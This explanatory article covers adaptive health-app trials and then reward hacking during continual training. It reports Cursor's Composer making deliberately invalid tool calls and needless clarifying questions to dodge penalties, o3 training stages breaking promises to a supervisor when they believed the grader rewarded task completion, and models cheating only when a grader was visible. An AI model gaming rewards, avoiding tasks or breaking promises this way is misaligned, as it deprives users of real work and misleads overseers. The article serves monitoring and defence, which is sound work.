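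1. Choose a state to test. They tested 16, combining morning or evening, about 28 or 100 seconds of recent brushing, prompts on 20% or 45% of recent occasions, and whether the person opened the app the day before.
2. For each weekly update in the real trial, divide the predicted advantage in that state by its standard deviation. This shows how far the estimate is from zero relative to its uncertainty.
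3. Fit a model to each of the 72 participants that predicts whether the person brushes, for how long, and whether they open the app.
4. Change the models so that a prompt has no effect on average in the chosen state, while keeping its effects in other states as close as possible to the fitted ones.
5. Rerun the whole trial 500 times with these models, using the real joining dates and update days. The algorithm starts from scratch each time.
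6. Compare the real curve from step 2 with the 500 simulated ones. If it moves well away from them, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The fitted models reproduced the trial's overall pattern well. Participants recorded no brushing at 47.3% of simulated decision times and 47.7% of real ones.

The test supported real learning for evenings when a participant had brushed for about 28 seconds on average, had received prompts on 20% of recent occasions and had not opened the app the day before. In this state the algorithm learned that a prompt helps, and the advantage it predicted from prompting moved away from the simulated curves.

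The predicted advantage also rose during the trial for mornings when brushing was equally poor and the app was unopened, but prompts had been sent on 45% of recent occasions. The simulations without an effect produced very similar curves, so chance is enough to explain this apparent learning. Prompts may still help in this state, but the trial doesn't provide good evidence that they do.

The algorithm also learned not to send prompts on mornings when a participant had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received prompts on 45% of recent occasions and had opened the app the day before. The test supported this too. The data overcame the algorithm's starting distribution, which had favoured prompts for people who had opened the app and put the predicted advantage of prompting in this state about 0.9 standard deviations above zero.

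The 16 results are not independent, because all the states share the same five coefficients. Testing many states also increases the chance of a false finding. If each state had a 5% chance of standing out by luck, we would expect 0.8 false findings. Trella and colleagues compare the curves by eye, whereas Ghosh and colleagues calculate the share of reruns that score at least as high as the real run. If 10 of 500 reruns do, the share is 2%.

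The simulator also assumes that prompts never reduce brushing, so it replaces any negative effect with zero. If a prompt's effect is positive on some days and negative on others but averages zero, this leaves a small positive effect in a simulation that should have none. That makes it harder to show that prompts help and easier to show that they don't, so the evidence for prompting in the evening state is somewhat stronger than the evidence against prompting good brushers in the morning.

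### What pooling does to personalisation

Oralytics used full pooling, learning one model from everyone's data, because each person's data were noisy. One person's brushing varied between occasions with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. If the algorithm sent prompts on half of that person's 140 decisions, the estimated effect of a prompt would have a standard error of 10.5 seconds. Pooling everyone's 10,080 decisions would reduce it to 1.2 seconds. An average effect of five seconds would therefore be hard to detect in one person's data but clear in the pooled data.

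The measured benefit of full pooling was nevertheless small. Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times with each approach. Average brushing was 69.72 seconds with full pooling and 69.38 with a separate model for each person. The difference is about five times its standard error, so it isn't due to chance in the simulations, but it is only 0.5%. At the 25th percentile of participants, the figures were 43.05 and 43.02 seconds, which are not detectably different.

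Full pooling also limits personalisation. The algorithm responds to a person's recent behaviour, but it treats any two people in the same state alike. Suppose prompts add ten seconds of brushing for 60% of people and remove ten seconds for the other 40%. The pooled estimate is +2 seconds, so the algorithm prompts everyone, and 40% of them brush less. A separate model for each person could protect that 40%, but after 140 decisions these models would still get the direction of the effect wrong for about one person in six. The Oralytics simulator rules out harmful prompts, so it leaves out the people whom pooling would hurt most, and the comparison may favour pooling as a result.

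Partial pooling is a compromise:

estimate = w × (person's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (group estimate)

w = (variance between people) / (variance between people + squared standard error of the person's own estimate)

If the true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of ten seconds, w is about 8% after the first week and 47% after ten weeks. The algorithm therefore starts with what works for the group and relies more on each person's own data as they accumulate.

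### Health outcomes and the second phase

Trella and colleagues left the trial's health outcomes to a separate analysis, which does not appear to be out as of early December 2026. Every participant had the learning algorithm, so the trial has no group with a fixed policy to show how much the learning helped.

A second phase is under way. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* lists a planned enrolment of 230 adults. Half get the digital coaching for 19 weeks, while the rest get only the toothbrush, standard instruction and feedback. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* gives a completion date of September 2027.

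*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this phase the app instead sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 0.5 and adapts only the timing. In the first trial, the app scheduled prompts using the brushing times that participants gave when they joined. When a participant received a prompt and brushed in the same half-day, the brushing came first 47.6% of the time. If an algorithm learns that prompts don't help in some state, the reason may therefore be only that they arrive too late.

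Early results from 20 people who have finished the second phase suggest that adaptive timing works better than the times people supplied themselves. The adaptive prompt time fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8% of brushing sessions, compared with 48.8% for the self-supplied times. These figures measure timing, not whether anyone brushed better. The final comparison will measure the effect of the whole coaching programme, because the control group gets no prompts. Isolating the benefit of adaptive timing would require another group that receives prompts at fixed times.

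### Lessons from LowSalt4Life 2

The LowSalt4Life 2 trial has a comparison group without learning. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which tests an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. The app can send a notification when a participant arrives at a grocery shop or restaurant. For the first two months, it does so with a fixed probability of 80%. The researchers then randomly assign these participants either to stay with the fixed rule or to move to a Thompson-sampling algorithm. Both groups have the same app, so comparing them can show what the learning adds.

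The algorithm has very little data. Gonzalez and colleagues expected two to four decisions per person a week, or 16 to 32 before the first update at two months. A second update follows at four months. More frequent updates would have taken too much computing time and added little information. The algorithm uses partial pooling, and its starting assumptions pull complicated effects strongly towards zero, so that a few unusual results don't produce extreme probabilities.

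A phone can't detect whether someone chooses less salty food, so the reward is 1 if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes. Gonzalez and colleagues expect this stand-in to become less reliable. A participant who has learned to choose low-salt food may stop needing the app, so the programme's success can lower the reward.

They also check that the software carries out the policy correctly. They group decisions into bands five percentage points wide by the intended probability of sending a notification, then compare that probability with how often the app sent one. The two differed significantly in three bands, which they considered acceptable. Separate checks for software failures revealed a data-collection problem after an update, and the team fixed it within days.

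An algorithm can only learn differences that its model includes. In simulations where a notification had the same effect in every situation, the simplest model had the lowest regret. When the effect depended on factors such as the time of day, that model did much worse than the others. The model the team chose did reasonably well in both cases. A resampling test can't reveal a difference that the algorithm's model leaves out, so designers also need to check the model against the data.

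### Detecting a change in the best option

When the best option changes during deployment, an ordinary average of past results changes slowly. If a wording succeeds in 60% of its first 1,000 uses and its true rate then falls to 40%, the average takes another 1,000 uses to fall to 50%.

A sliding window uses only the last W results. Discounting old data keeps every result but multiplies its weight by a number λ, below 1, each time a new one arrives. (This is separate from the discount factor for future rewards.) For success rates near 50%, the standard errors are:

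sliding window: 0.5 / √W

discounted data: 0.5 × √[(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)]

The table shows how quickly each method forgets the results from before a change:

| Method | Standard error | New results until half the old weight is gone | Until 90% is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 50 | 7.1 points | 25 | 45 |
| Discounting, λ = 0.96 | 7.1 points | 17 | 57 |
| Window of 200 | 3.5 points | 100 | 180 |
| Discounting, λ = 0.99 | 3.5 points | 69 | 230 |

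Halving the noise in the estimates makes both discounting and a sliding window about four times slower to respond to change. At the same noise level, discounting responds sooner than a window, but old data affects its estimates for longer. Both methods also discard useful evidence when nothing has changed.

A restart avoids this by keeping all data until a test signals a change, then starting again. Suppose the app checks each block of 50 results for a wording that has been succeeding 60% of the time. If it restarts whenever a block has 23 or fewer successes, it detects a fall to 40% after about 59 results on average, but it has a 47% chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 results when nothing has changed. If it restarts only at 20 or fewer successes, the chance of a false alarm drops to 7%, but detection takes about 89 results. Restarts suit sudden, rare changes, while windows and discounting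 are better for gradual drift.

Reward can fall without the best option changing. If winter weather lowers the success rates of both wordings by ten points, the same wording is still better. Designers should therefore track the difference between options, which requires recent results for each. If the app makes two decisions a day and tries a neglected wording in 5% of them, collecting 50 results for that wording takes about 500 days. HeartSteps made five decisions a day and kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 20% and 80%, so it could collect 50 results for either sending or not sending one in about 50 days.

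LowSalt4Life 2 handles change by adding terms to its model after days 56 and 112 so that the effect of a notification can differ between periods. This works like a planned partial restart, but it can miss a change in the middle of a period. In the Oralytics data, adaptive timing followed one participant's gradual drift in brushing time, but did worse than fixed times for another participant whose routine varied widely from day to day. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing settings before deployment in simulations with different amounts of drift.

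### Checks in order

The early checks are cheap and can reveal faults that would make the later ones meaningless.

1. Replay the logged states through the saved version of the algorithm and confirm that it gives the same action probabilities. Mark every decision that a fallback rule made.
2. Compare the intended probabilities with how often the agent took each action, and confirm that the actions reached users in time to have an effect.
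3. Check that the reward still measures what the designers want, using a separate measurement if possible.
4. Count the recent trials of each option in each important state, and compare them with the number needed to detect the smallest difference that matters.
5. Simulate the deployment with a difference of that size built in. If the algorithm rarely finds it, a negative result in the real data means little.
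6. Simulate the deployment with no difference, rerun the algorithm at least several hundred times, and see how often chance produces a pattern as strong as the real one. Choose the states and the score before looking at the results.
7. Compare the difference between options in recent data with the difference in earlier data, to see whether the best option has changed.
8. Compare users of the learning agent with a randomly chosen group under a fixed policy, using the outcome that the designers care about.

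## Catching unwanted strategies as learning continues

An agent that learns too slowly may never find its best action. Continued learning is also risky, because months after launch the agent may discover a harmful way to earn reward. A safety test samples behaviour at only one stage of learning, so every later update makes the result less reliable.

Suppose a language model writes the reminder app's messages, and the developers regularly update its weights using the rewards. Because the step counter counts shaking as steps, a message telling users to shake their phones to keep their streak would earn the reward. This is reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. If the model writes such a message once in 100,000 times at launch, a test of 1,000 messages has only a 1% chance of including one.

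### How a rare strategy spreads

Each update raises the probability of some outputs and lowers that of others. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for the effect on any trait of the outputs, including traits that the reward does not target. Let ω be an output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The trait's average level then changes by the covariance between ω and the trait, an equation that biologists already use for natural selection. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, it follows that

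odds of the trait after the update = odds before × (average ω with the trait) / (average ω without it)

If that ratio is 1.1 at every update, the messages about shaking the phone spread like this:

| Updates since launch | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all messages | 0.001% | 0.017% | 0.3% | 5% | 48% |
| Chance that a test of 1,000 messages includes one | 1% | 16% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

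With daily updates, the strategy would probably go unnoticed for the first month and make up nearly half of all messages after four.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a very small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, and the formula tracked the change closely. The models had an incentive to follow hints because choosing an answer that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing among four options.

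Developers can sometimes forecast such changes from how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favours it, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. Across 318 training runs, predicted and actual gains in each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79. The developers then used filters and reward changes to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting. Such forecasts cover only behaviours that someone has thought to measure.

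Chance also matters when a strategy is rare. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes models that can use a familiar key, which usually works, or switch to a hammer. When the switch appeared in 1 in 23 decisions in the original training text, nine of ten runs with small groups of samples learned it. When it was rarer, reinforcement learning tended to strengthen use of the key, although some runs still learned to switch. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under a particular rule, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. A strategy can therefore spread to situations where the training log contains no example of it.

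### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Of the models that Cursor updates from users' responses, the code-suggestion model Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

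0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by making no suggestion whenever p is below 25%, as the designers intended. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and their acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a harder job, and its update cycle takes about five hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor releases the new version only if tests, including its own benchmark, show no significant loss of ability. At full speed, this produces about 34 versions a week. The short cycle keeps the training data close to what the current model would produce. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data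 would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Jackson and colleagues tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains for a mature product, and they are reported without margins of error.

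Measures of this kind can also improve because the model avoids hard requests. Suppose it makes one edit for each of 100 requests, and users keep 95% of the edits on the 80 easy requests and 50% of those on the 20 hard ones, or 86 in total. If the model stops editing on the hard requests, users keep 76 of 80 edits. The share kept rises from 86% to 95%, but users get ten fewer useful edits.

### Two ways that Composer avoided bad rewards

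Something similar happened in training. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail.

In a simplified version of the reward, success earns 1 and failure earns −1, so attempting a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6. A broken call avoids this penalty because it adds nothing to the training data. Each failed attempt therefore makes the agent less likely to try again and more likely to make a broken call. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed this exploit, but they fixed it by including broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

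In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code that it did not write. This exploit was harder to correct because clarifying questions are often useful when a request is ambiguous, and Cursor could not just penalise them all. A quirk in the reward also meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited. Cursor was monitoring the share of responses that contained edits, saw it fall sharply and changed the reward to stabilise it.

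In both cases, avoiding the task was safer than attempting it, just as staying silent is safer for Tab. Designers can check for this before launch by listing every way an agent can end a task, including outcomes that the software leaves out of its records, and working out the reward for each.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users but also harder to hide, because people trying to get work done will complain, which turns each attempt into a bug report. This argument works well for faults that users notice and the company records as complaints. It is weaker for faults such as a hidden security hole, which the user may accept and keep. Complaints also don't help if the data pipeline discards the example, as it did with the broken calls.

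### Reward-seeking at different stages of training

Composer's exploits don't require a concept of reward, since training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to avoid a penalty. A more general possibility is reward-seeking, in which a model forms beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and acts on those beliefs. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests cannot identify it.

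Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tune one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers, say, single quotation marks in code and the users prefer double ones. A second copy gets documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

grader gap = rate of single quotes when the grader wants them − rate when the users want them

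A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. Teaching the model only about the grader would not be enough, because the model might assume that users want what the grader rewards.

They applied this to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each stage, they trained 36 copies, covering three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew over training. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

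They also tested honesty, comparing an early and a late stage. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

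In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. A safety test using the right-hand beliefs would be misleading because promise-breaking fell from 24% to 9%, making the late model look safer than the early one. With the other belief, the late model broke its promise more than twice as often as the early model.

Two results give the method some support. It mostly identified the right authority in models that the researchers had trained to please a known one, although a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The average grader gap was also larger in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards, at 86 points compared with 33 for the original.

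The evidence about training is narrower. It comes from one run, and the increase was clear on some tasks but mixed on others, possibly because models did not always recall the documents. These o3 versions also had no safety training, and most users would never encounter them. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project from December 2026, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find it. More reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce more reward-seeking, at least on this measure.

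Counting successful hacks may not reveal that a model is reasoning more about oversight as training continues. A comment on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* quotes OpenAI's separate study of the o3 run, which found very low rates of successful reward hacking over the stages it examined, even though reasoning about oversight increased.

Researchers have also reached different conclusions about how far reward hacking spreads. According to the review of earlier work in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that after learning to hack Anthropic's coding environments, a model also became willing to commit sabotage and cooperate with malicious people. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a later Anthropic experiment by Qi and colleagues, who trained a version of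 Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. It cheated on graded tasks but refused harmful requests as reliably as the ordinary model, unless the prompt said the request would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A test without a visible grader would have missed that exception.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers usually train a model on many kinds of task so that it does not rely on tricks specific to one. This variety can instead encourage the model to work out what the grader checks and do that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking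 reward.

Suppose training has 10,000 episodes, and each episode in which a strategy earns extra reward multiplies its odds by e^0.001. A trick that works in one environment starts with odds of 1 to 100, and general reward-seeking starts with odds of 1 to 10,000. If all the episodes use that one environment, the odds of both strategies grow by the same factor and the trick stays 100 times as common. If the episodes are split equally among 100 environments, the trick earns extra reward in only 100 episodes and its odds rise by about 11%. Reward-seeking can earn extra reward in all 10,000 episodes, so its odds grow by a factor of about 22,000 and it ends up about 200 times as common as the trick.

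An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to prevail. Plotted against the initial frequency of reward-seeking on log-log axes, the variety required is roughly a straight line.

However, doing what the user asked also works across environments, so variety gives reward-seeking an advantage over honest effort only where graders reward something other than what the designers want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. There is also evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond the areas covered in training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial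 traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some in other areas. The prediction that variety favours reward-seeking is therefore a good reason to find and repair flawed graders before adding more environments, but not to avoid variety.

### What theorems about optimal agents imply

Some of the best-known arguments about dangerous agents concern optimal ones. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues define a position's power as the best future reward an agent could get from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. *The Selfish Machine* cites Turner's work in connection with instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal.

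Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three other final states. It earns reward only for the final state it reaches. If we consider every way of assigning four different rewards to these states, one of the three has the highest reward in 3/4 of cases, so an optimal agent stays on in those cases. If each reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average value of staying on is 3/4 and that of shutting down is 1/2.

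An untrained agent that chooses at random stays on in half of all cases, whatever the final rewards are. As it learns which states its first choice leads to, that share can rise towards three quarters. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes or whether a particular learner reaches that share, and an agent that keeps shutting down may never discover the other states. A 2022 follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli also applies to some agents that are not optimal, because it replaces optimality with a weaker condition, roughly that changing the agent's target can redirect its choices.

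Neither result shows that a given deployed agent will seek power. The theorems concern how many reward functions make seeking power optimal, but designers choose just one, and a reward function that values shutting down on request above everything else makes shutting down optimal. The theorems still give a reason to repeat shutdown tests as an agent learns, since an agent that shuts down readily at launch may not yet have learned what staying on makes possible.

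Turner, writing as turntrout, later argued that trained agents need not pursue reward. In this view, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computation came before it. Theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy don't show otherwise, because they assume far more thorough exploration than real agents carry out. Turner's example is a person who could become addicted to a drug. The drug would be very rewarding, but a person who foresees the addiction can avoid the drug, so its reward never shapes their behaviour.

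One reply is that a model may not need unusual exploration to learn the difference between the task and the reward. If graders make mistakes in ordinary training, they regularly reward the model for something other than the intended behaviour. In a related argument that doesn't assume optimality, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann say training could produce models that act deceptively for higher reward, learn goals that carry over to new situations, and pursue those goals by seeking power.

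The evidence from 2026 supports Turner's claim that pursuing reward is not inevitable. Composer's exploits don't require a concept of reward, and the Olmo replication found no effect. But the stronger claim that training will not produce reward-seeking no longer looks right. Besides the o3 results, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. None of this is evidence of power-seeking, since breaking a promise to finish a coding task doesn't give the model any lasting options.

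### When to retest

The spread formula can set the time between tests. Designers first choose the largest share of outputs they could tolerate from an unwanted strategy. If its odds multiply by g at each update, then

updates between tests ≤ ln(odds at the limit / odds that the test can detect) / ln g

A test of 1,000 outputs has a 95% chance of including at least one example if the strategy makes up 0.3% of outputs. With 10,000 outputs, that falls to 0.03%. The table uses a limit of 5% and gives times for a five-hour cycle:

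| Growth in odds per update | Interval with 1,000 outputs | Interval with 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58 updates (12 days) | 105 updates (22 days) |
| 10% | 30 updates (6 days) | 54 updates (11 days) |
| 50% | 7 updates (35 hours) | 12 updates (60 hours) |
| 100% | 4 updates (20 hours) | 7 updates (35 hours) |

A test ten times as large less than doubles the interval, so against fast growth it is better to test more often.

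Designers can estimate g for a known exploit even if it is too rare to appear in a test. They save examples of it, calculate the probability of each under the old and new weights, and divide the new probability by the old. For exploits that nobody has found yet, they can use the fastest growth they have seen in any behaviour.

The limit on an agent's cheating rate should depend on how often it has a chance to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports December 2026 results from the security company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. At that rate, an agent that meets 100 such situations has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

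Developers should also compare each new version with a fixed early version. If editing falls by 1% with every release, no comparison between consecutive releases looks alarming, but at 34 releases a week the total fall after a week is 29%. Tests should include tasks with and without a visible grader, and samples from real use. A speaker in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* says the model can sometimes tell when it is running in a fake environment. Developers should retest immediately after a change to the reward, the tools or the kind of user, because the change can make a previously useless strategy effective.

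Højmark and colleagues' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), recommends auditing versions during training as well as after release. Outside auditors need access to those versions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a four-month assessment in which Apollo Research is to check, among other things, whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's Alex Meinke complained in early December that OpenAI was limiting the assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, which covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. If the auditors see only part of the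 training, they can't rule out that such an incentive arose in the rest.

### When to stop updating

Updates are worth their risk only while there is something useful left to learn. Designers can judge this from the spread of rewards among a model's responses to the same prompt, because the Beam report finds that reward rises in proportion to that spread. Once nearly all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, further updates bring little improvement but can still change other traits. Designers can then freeze the weights and resume updates when the spread returns, for example when users bring new kinds of task.

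Developers should stop sooner if the reward keeps rising while a separate measure of what they want stays level or falls. For the reminder app, that measure could be location data showing whether people with recorded walks had left the house. For Composer, it could be the number of requests that end in working code, including those where the model asked a question or made a broken call. A third reason to stop is that testing takes too long. If a proper safety test takes two days and the permitted interval is 35 hours, the developer has to release less often or make smaller updates.

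### When and how far to roll back

If an unwanted strategy exceeds the limit, restoring an earlier version is usually the quickest fix. The last version to pass its safety test may not be early enough, because the strategy may already have been growing by then. If its share of outputs grows by 10% per update, a strategy that now makes up 5% of outputs made up 0.3% 30 updates ago and 0.001% 90 updates ago. Designers can score the saved examples under each stored version to see when the growth began.

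They also have to correct the reward before training resumes. If they go back 30 updates and continue with the same reward, the strategy will be at 5% again after another 30 updates. A correction can change which loophole earns the most reward, so they need to test the first few versions after it at short intervals.

Going back 30 updates on a five-hour cycle also discards about six days of useful learning. If the strategy is only annoying, such as asking needless questions, it may be better to correct the reward and let further training remove the habit. If it could cause serious harm, the designers should restore the old version at once, even though that learning is lost.

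Restoring an agent's old weights doesn't undo what it has already done, such as adding faulty code to a customer's program, and can't free it from a trap. It also doesn't erase notes the agent has saved outside its weights. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that a bad goal may arise only in response to rare inputs during deployment and then spread between copies through the channels they share. A rollback therefore has to include any memory that the restored version will read.
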